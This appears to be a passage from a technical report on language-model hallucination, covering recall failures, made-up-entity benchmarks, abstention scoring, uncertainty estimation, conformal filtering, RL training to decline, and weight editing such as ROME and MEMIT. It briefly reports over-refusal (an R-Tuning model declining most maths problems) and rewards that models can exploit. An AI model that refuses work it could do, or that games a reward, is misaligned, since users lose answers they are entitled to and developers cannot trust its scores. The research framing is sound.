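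Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking, the text a model generates to work on a question before answering. They collected eight responses to each question, about 4.5 million in all, and had a judge model grade them. They counted a question as passed if more than half of a model's gradable responses were correct. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and as known if it passed all four knowledge questions.

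The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts (26–34% in a later version of the paper). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall without it. For GPT-5, such facts made up 33.7% of the total, and thinking recovered 64% of them, or 21.5 percentage points.

The published percentages also show what kind of failure remains when thinking is on.

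| Model | Known | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known | Recall failures as a share of facts not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.9% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.8% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 84.1% | 12.2% | 3.7% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% | 89% |

Small models make errors mostly because they lack the facts, while the best models mostly fail to recall facts they have encoded. Failed recall also explains most of the difficulty with rare facts. GPT-5 had encoded 90.7% of facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 98.4% from the most visited fifth, a gap of about 8 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 52.9% of those from the least visited pages and 77.8% of those from the most visited, a gap of about 25 points.

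Reversing the questions had a similar effect, lowering GPT-5's recall of encoded facts from 83% to 74%. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were slightly easier than the direct ones, so the model had stored the connection in a form it could recognise. Thinking narrowed the recall gap from nine points to two.

These results cover facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data and which many other websites copy. The share of recall failures could be much lower for facts in a local archive or a company's files. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested three models on obscure subjects and found that they had rarely learned the correct answer. The newest models in the WikiProfile study date from late 2025, and nobody has published the same breakdown for their successors.

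The definition of storage is also generous. Calderon and colleagues infer storage from the model's behaviour, not its internals, and the passage they supply (typically about 100 words) may help the model guess. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model passed each question 90% of the time, independently, it would count as having encoded 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. The real distortion must be smaller, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, but the gap between storage and recall partly reflects the stricter test for knowledge.

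### Why thinking recovers facts

Thinking helps models answer these questions, even though most of them need no reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons in *Thinking to Recall*. One is that the extra tokens give the model more computation before it has to answer. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The benefit disappeared when the filler became too long.

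The rest of the benefit comes from related facts that the model recalls while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the thinking, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the list to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain. Recalling facts also creates a risk, because the model may invent them. The researchers checked every intermediate fact by web search and found that thinking that included a false one was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

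Developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming problems, and this training doesn't seem to make them use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to think step by step improved the factual recall of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points on two benchmarks.

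Thinking helps much less with facts that a model hasn't stored. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the WikiProfile study, reports that thinking recovers only 5–15% of them. Testers can therefore turn thinking on as a rough check of an error's cause. If the model then answers correctly, it had probably stored the fact.

### Random draws and misread evidence

If a model gives a wrong answer in three samples out of 100, the immediate cause is random sampling. Always choosing the most likely token would remove that error but can cause others. Suppose the correct answer is Saint Petersburg, and the model gives "Saint" a probability of 30%, "St." 25%, and "Mos", the start of Moscow, 35%. The correct city has 55% in total, but the most likely single token leads to Moscow. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that errors of this kind, in which the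 right answer has the most total probability but the model produces a wrong one, make up a growing share of errors as models get larger.

*From Architecture to Output* tested for misread evidence by giving misleading documents to five pairs of small models. The models in each pair had the same training data and size, but only one used attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw directly on any earlier token. The models without attention made just as many errors when answering from memory, but they adopted false statements from the supplied text less often. This suggests that the two kinds of error arise in different parts of a model, though the models tested are much smaller than current commercial ones.

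### Questions about things that do not exist

A question can itself contain the error. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that appeared in none of Dolma's 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, and also asked questions that presume it does, such as what it means or where it happened.

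Jung and Gonen's hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which the model didn't abstain, as judged by another model. Saying that the thing doesn't exist counts as abstaining. These are the rates for a subset of made-up terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | Questions about its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 21.5% |
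| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6% of the terms when asked about them directly, but explained 42% when asked what they meant. In those cases the model could often have recognised the problem, and the wording of the question caused the error. The largest Qwen and Llama models invented more than smaller ones from the same families. Models trained to reason tended to do worse than others, but gpt-oss-20b did better with more reasoning. Its medium-effort figures leave out the many cases where it reached the length limit before answering.

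Across models and question types, the rates for made-up terms correlated strongly with behaviour on rare real things (0.78) and much less with behaviour on common ones (0.31). Made-up terms may therefore be an easy way to study how models handle obscure subjects for which nobody has an answer key.

Some of the terms may be real even though they don't appear in Dolma. Jung and Gonen found 4.6% of the terms they rechecked with a web search, but excluding those didn't change the findings. A model can also have a low rate because it is too cautious, and the models that abstained most on made-up terms also tended to abstain more on real ones. Of 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read, 11 contained false information about something else. When asked about the Delta Air train crash, one model responded that it didn't know of such an event and then described a collision with a shuttle train at Los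 Angeles airport. Chatbots that search the web often avoid these errors because their searches find no matches.

### Errors that snowball

One mistake in a long answer can lead to others. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how this effect changes with model size, using three families of open models with up to 32 billion weights. The table shows the results for the Qwen 3 family on questions that call for long answers, and its third column combines the first two.

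| Model | Claims unsupported at the start of an answer | Relative rise by the end | Implied share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% |

The paper's title overstates this result. The largest model's error rate rises the most over an answer, but it still ends far below the smallest model's. Part of the rise could also come from answers moving from well-known facts to obscure ones.

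Comparing neighbouring claims gives better evidence that one error leads to another. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one in the 0.6B model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8B model. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti used only answers containing both kinds of claim, which partly controls for difficult topics.

*From Architecture to Output* tested what causes later errors in an answer by replacing the first error and letting the model continue. This halved the number of later errors, whether the replacement was true or false. The later errors therefore seem to come from the model elaborating on its own particular mistake.

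Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing. A stronger model ran alongside to identify where the two disagreed most. At those places, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of tokens with unusually large disagreement, while keeping the models' average disagreement the same. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% in six models. A developer with a stronger model would usually just use it, so this method is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a correction.

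Errors can also become harder to detect when several models work in sequence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false facts through a chain of four stages. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points from the first stage to the last, because later stages worked the false facts into plausible conclusions. Checking between stages instead of only at the end lowered the share of false facts that survived by 42 percentage points, though the final texts were somewhat less coherent.

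### A fault tree for one wrong answer

Engineers combine causes like these in a fault tree, a hazard-analysis diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur to produce the event above the gate, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough to produce that event, and their probabilities add if no two occur together.

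Suppose that users ask a chatbot with a search tool in what year various little-known composers died. All the probabilities are invented.

```
User is told a false year as fact                   5.5%
OR
|-- A. Wrong answer from the weights                3.0%
|   AND
|   |-- Search finds no useful document              20%
|   |-- Model's preferred answer is wrong            30%
|   |   OR
|   |   |-- Training text was false or outdated       2%
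|   |   |-- Fact was too rare to learn               10%
|   |   |-- Fact is stored but not recalled          12%
|   |   |-- Early mistake leads the model astray      3%
|   |   `-- Random draw picks a wrong token           3%
|   `-- Model answers instead of declining           50%
|-- B. Wrong answer from a document                 2.0%
|   AND
|   |-- Search finds a relevant document             80%
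|   `-- Document leads to a wrong year              2.5%
|       OR
|       |-- Document is false or outdated           1.0%
|       `-- Model misreads it                       1.5%
`-- C. False premise                                0.5%
    AND
    |-- Composer is alive or never existed            1%
    `-- Model gives a year anyway                    50%
```

Branch A, for example, is 20% × 30% × 50% = 3%. An engineer can use the tree to see where each correction acts and how much it could achieve.

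| Correction | Change in the tree | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.5% |
| Editing the weights to fix facts learned from false text | 2% becomes 0 | 5.3% |
| Thinking that recovers half of the unrecalled facts | 12% becomes 6% | 4.9% |
| Declining more often when no document turns up | 50% in branch A becomes 20% | 3.7% |
| Better search | 20% becomes 5%, and 80% becomes 95% | 3.6% |
| A separate checker that stops 60% of false answers | Acts on the total | 2.2% |

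Better search reduces the number of errors in branch A but slightly increases the number in branch B, because the model relies on documents more often. Editing helps little here because few of the errors come from false training text.

The multiplication in branch A is probably wrong, because a composer who is hard to find by searching is also likely to be rare in the training text. If the model's preferred answer is wrong 80% rather than 30% of the time when the search fails, branch A rises to 8% and the total to 10.5%. Measuring each probability separately, over all composers, would then underestimate the failure rate by almost half.

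The boxes under "Model's preferred answer is wrong" also overlap. When a model has barely learned a date, it spreads its probability over many years, and random sampling determines which one the user sees. The fact's rarity and the sampling both contribute to the error, so an engineer has to assign it to one box or count it twice. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists fifteen ways systems built on language models fail, and warns that these failures often interact and stay hidden in tests.

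Correcting one cause of error can also make another worse. Thinking helps the model recall facts, but it also gives the model more chances to invent one and build on it. If thinking halved the recall failures but doubled the early mistakes from 3% to 6%, the total would fall only to 5.2%, half the improvement in the table. Only measuring the whole system again after each change can show whether this has happened.

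## Expressing doubt and declining to answer

A chatbot avoids a hallucination when it declines a question it would have got wrong, but it is less useful if it declines questions it would have got right. To decline well, it needs an incentive to do so and a good estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Why right/wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by declining, however unsure it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates responses to real user chats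 out of ten. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors, but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower because it declined more questions.

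Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, and so end up with models that guess. The pretraining lower bound explains why a base model makes errors, and these incentives help explain why so many remain after later training.

### Answering only above a threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed that each test question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right:

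expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The net score on AA-Omniscience corresponds to t = 0.5.

Exams have long penalized wrong answers, as India's JEE entrance exam does and the American SAT used to. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. No single penalty suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Stating the penalty allows one model to be best whatever the penalty is, whereas with a hidden penalty the best model depends on which one the tester chose.

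In one test of a simple method for declining, four models released in 2025 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
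| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check prevented between two and four wrong answers for each right answer it removed. But it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

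Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They usually declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Ways to estimate doubt

Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a model that stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC and very poor calibration.

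The figures below come from three studies and from the two-answer check above. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy and a probe. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested word probabilities and another probe. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked commercial models to state their confidence on SimpleQA. The models and questions differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

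| Method | What goes in | What comes out | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | Their average | 0.60–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | A request for a confidence figure | The figure the model gives | 0.56–0.84 |
| Agreement | Two or more answers to the same question | Whether they agree | Roughly 0.63–0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, grouped by meaning | A number that is zero if all agree | 0.79 |
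| Probe | The model's internal activations | An estimated probability of being right | 0.53–0.69 |

Word probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the software calculates them anyway, but they reflect doubt about the wording as well as doubt about the facts. A model that divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks unsure even though both give the same answer. By contrast, Damani and colleagues found that a model that reasons first usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the words of its final answer get a high probability even when the answer is wrong.

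Stated confidence is much more useful from some models than from others. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.84, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking 0.78, Grok 4 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.56. Gemini answered the most questions correctly, so a model can be more accurate than others even though its stated confidence is a worse guide to which of its answers are wrong.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues popularised in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording. Its simpler version works as follows:

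1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy H is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, H is 0.90, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct protein mutation and sometimes a similar one, which raises the entropy.

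The AUROC of 0.79 is an average over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.69. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now very old. The method can also group answers wrongly. It separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, which raised a false alarm. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one.

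A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Developers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Running it takes little extra compute, but it may not work as well on new subjects. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse on questions from a dataset it wasn't trained on.

Methods based on agreement miss errors that a model repeats consistently, such as Llama 3's choice of tetracycline. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A probe could catch some consistent errors because it learns from answers marked right or wrong, provided that the marks are correct. Comparing answers from different models may also help.

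### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold lowers the share of answers that are wrong, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident on 400 of them, 80% on 200, 60% on 200 and 30% on the other 200.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right answers withheld | Score with a 3-point penalty |
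|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28% | 0 | −120 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 17.5% | 60 | 240 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 10% | 180 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 5% | 340 | 320 |

With a 3-point penalty, the score is highest at the matching threshold of 0.75. Even at that threshold, the model withholds a quarter of the 720 answers it would have got right. It can give more of these answers without also giving more wrong ones only if its doubt is estimated better.

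The effect of the threshold also depends on calibration. If the model were right on only 60% of the questions where it is 80% confident, the share of wrong answers at the 0.75 threshold would be 17% rather than 10%.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set the threshold from marked examples, so they work even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. For long answers, a developer gives every claim a confidence score and deletes the claims below a cut-off. To delete enough claims that 90% of answers are free of errors, the developer can:

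1. Collect 99 answers and have people check every claim in them.
2. Find the lowest cut-off for each answer that removes all its false claims.
3. Sort these 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the 90th.

A new answer also has a lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. If the answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. So there is at least a 90% chance that its cut-off is no higher than the one the developer chose, in which case the developer's cut-off removes all the false claims.

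This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the method then deletes more true claims, and an empty answer counts as free of errors. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Suppose 95% of questions are about films and 5% are about drug doses. If 92% of the filtered film answers and 52% of the filtered dose answers are free of errors, the overall figure is 90%. A nurse who asked only about doses would get an answer with an error almost half the time.

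The calibration answers and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that they behave as if someone had shuffled them together. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested what happens when they are not, by setting the cut-off with claims that GPT-4 had generated for an earlier study and then filtering the claims of an open model. The paper found that the filter was not robust to this change.

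The guarantee can fail even if users' questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines the effect of changing the temperature or the quantization (the precision of the stored weights), using eight small models and four datasets. These changes altered the confidence scores, so tests under the original settings substantially overstated reliability in use. A company that switches to a cheaper version of its model would therefore need to recalibrate.

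### Training models to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A developer can therefore use the scores to encourage declining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same question. As a result, declining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and less likely when the reverse is true.

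They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. These are Llama's average results when it also received retrieved documents:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Trained with right/wrong scoring | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Trained with TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

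Scoring answers only as right or wrong almost eliminated declining, as expected from the argument about incentives. Compared with the version scored this way, TruthRL gave 28.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 7.8 points fewer right ones, so roughly one in five of the answers it withheld would have been right. For Qwen without documents, wrong answers fell by 57.7 points and right answers by 10.0 points.

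Such training can generalise badly, as it did with an older method, R-Tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions that it never answers correctly in many attempts. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a model with their version of R-Tuning, then tested it on school mathematics, which was not part of that training. It declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83.0%, and the TruthRL model solved 84.6%.

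Raising the reward for declining makes a model answer less often. When Wei, Yang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers on one test fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduce accuracy only slightly, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR* (2026), Pan, Zhao and colleagues adjust the reward according to how much the model's sampled answers agree. This beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

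Damani and colleagues instead train the model to state its confidence accurately. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. At p = 0.6, reporting q = 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while reporting q = 1 gives only 0.2.

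Without the first c in the formula, the model could get the best possible reward by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns about rewards that models can exploit in this way.

RLCR reduced the average gap between Qwen2.5 7B's confidence and its accuracy (its calibration error) from 37 to 3 percentage points on the kind of question the model was trained on. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. On six other sets of questions, the gap fell from 46 points to 21. That is still large enough that a user who set a confidence threshold of 75% on a subject outside the training could get far more errors than expected.

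Wu and colleagues (revised January 2026) first tried training a four-billion-weight Qwen model with thresholds stated in the prompt, but the model hardly adjusted to the threshold and declined too often even when the prompt allowed guessing. They then trained the model to state its confidence, using essentially the same reward as RLCR. On very hard mathematics problems, the model's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90, above GPT-5's 0.71. Its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training.

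That skill carried over only partly to facts. The model became better at ranking its answers on SimpleQA, where its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Its calibration error was 46 points, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45 but far above GPT-5's 10, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with leading models. The small model got only 6% of the questions right and was still much too confident.

### The dispute over declining

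OpenAI argues in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Wei, Yang and colleagues write that in law or medicine a misleading answer can do far more harm than no answer. The opposing argument is that people use chatbots to get answers, and every method above withholds some correct ones. Users may also prefer a confident chatbot and stop using one that often declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so developers have to guess which errors matter to users.

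The measured trade-offs favour declining to answer in a wide range of uses. For TruthRL with Llama, the trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good (7.8/28.9). For the two-answer check, the break-even point ranges from about 0.23 for GPT-5 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures hold only if declining does the user no harm beyond the missing answer.

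A model can also express doubt without refusing. It can give a season instead of an exact birthday, label its answer a guess, or request missing information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training that gives a model a reward for declining an unanswerable question and an extra reward for explaining what is missing. For example, if a nurse asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, a request for the weight is much more useful than "I don't know".

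### When "I don't know" is a safe state

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it moves to a safe state when something goes wrong. On many railways, an electric current through the rails allows a signal to show green. If the power fails or a wire breaks, the signal turns red and trains stop. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its control system has to keep working after a fault.

A model can safely answer "I don't know" if the user can wait or look elsewhere. A quiz writer can drop the question, and a nurse with a drug handbook can look up the answer. In an emergency with no other source, declining may be as dangerous as a wrong answer. The designer therefore has to plan what the user will do when the model declines, such as phoning a pharmacist.

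The railway signal turns red because the fault cuts the current. A chatbot normally answers unless something detects doubt, so an undetected error reaches the user as an ordinary answer. In the two-answer test, GPT-5 withheld about two-thirds of its wrong answers but still answered 14% of all questions incorrectly. A service that answers only when it has found supporting evidence is closer to the railway design, because a failed search leads to a refusal. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends refusing when evidence is absent and using semantic entropy as a further safety check.

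Process engineers also count spurious trips, in which a safety system shuts down a plant that was working properly. These shutdowns interrupt production, and operators may be tempted to bypass a system that trips too often. Similarly, GPT-5's check withheld right answers to about 7% of the questions. If such refusals lead users to switch to a chatbot that always guesses, the check no longer protects them.

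## Correcting facts by editing model weights

Abstention can stop a model from answering 82 when a user asks how many moons Saturn has, but the user still doesn't get the right number. Model editing is meant to correct the answer through a small, targeted change to the model's weights, without retraining. Most methods can make a model prefer a new answer to an old one, but it is much harder to make the model use the new fact consistently and to leave its other knowledge intact. Editing suits facts that a model has learned wrongly or that have since changed. It helps less with the best models' main problem, which is failing to recall facts they have stored.

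### Layers as a key-value store

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer updates these numbers by adding to them. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately.

The feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Many researchers treat W as a key-value store, in which the key k represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v holds facts about it, such as its location in Seattle. All the facts share the same weights, so changing W to edit the value for one key usually changes the values for other keys.

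Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find out which parts of a model recall a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the software saves every hidden state.
2. In the second, the software adds random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the city wrong.
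3. In the third, it adds the same noise but restores one hidden state from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that state carries information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

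Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that editing a fact where tracing locates it doesn't make the edit more successful. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and edited each fact in several layers. In layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. A successful edit to a layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact there.

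### ROME: changing one fact

Meng and colleagues also developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the matrix W in one middle layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

1. **Choose the key k\*.** The software puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", runs the model on each, and averages the vector k at the last token of the name.
2. **Compute the value v\*.** An optimisation procedure searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the feed-forward block's output at that token. The procedure also tries to keep the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
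3. **Change W** so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The edited matrix W′ is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is the old value, and ᵀ turns a column vector into a row. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of ordinary text, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Λ is the gap between the new and old values, scaled so that W′k\* equals v\*. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

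Suppose keys have only two components, and the first is usually much larger than the second in ordinary text, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), a key of (1, 0) receives 10% of the change in value and a key of (0, 1) receives 90%. Without C, each would receive 50%. ROME shifts the disturbance towards directions that are rare in ordinary text, but can't eliminate it.

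To test ROME, Meng and colleagues created CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign a low probability. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary training on the new statement did almost as well on reworded prompts, but the score for similar subjects fell to 10.3%.

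ROME edits work in only one direction. Editing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer requires a second edit.

### Making thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first computes the hidden state that each new fact needs at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. The change to W in each layer is:

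Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between the facts' target values and their current values. C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C. Increasing its weight protects existing knowledge but makes the edited model fit the new facts less closely.

MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J in bulk. The edited model got 96.7% of them right, and 89.7% when the prompts were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as the original model's 27.0%. When the researchers instead used ROME to insert the facts one at a time, the model got only 21.0% of them right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

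MEMIT compromises between fitting new facts and preserving old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead allow only changes that leave a chosen set of old facts alone. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and calculate a projection P, which removes any part of a change that would affect those keys:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-component example, if every preserved key had the form (x, 0), AlphaEdit would make the whole change through the second component, and a key of (1, 0) would keep exactly its old value. Real keys use every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit treats the barely used directions as free to change, and its protection is only approximate.

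After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in successive batches, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. But AlphaEdit lowered the score for similar subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%, so protecting a sample of Wikipedia facts did not protect many facts about these subjects.

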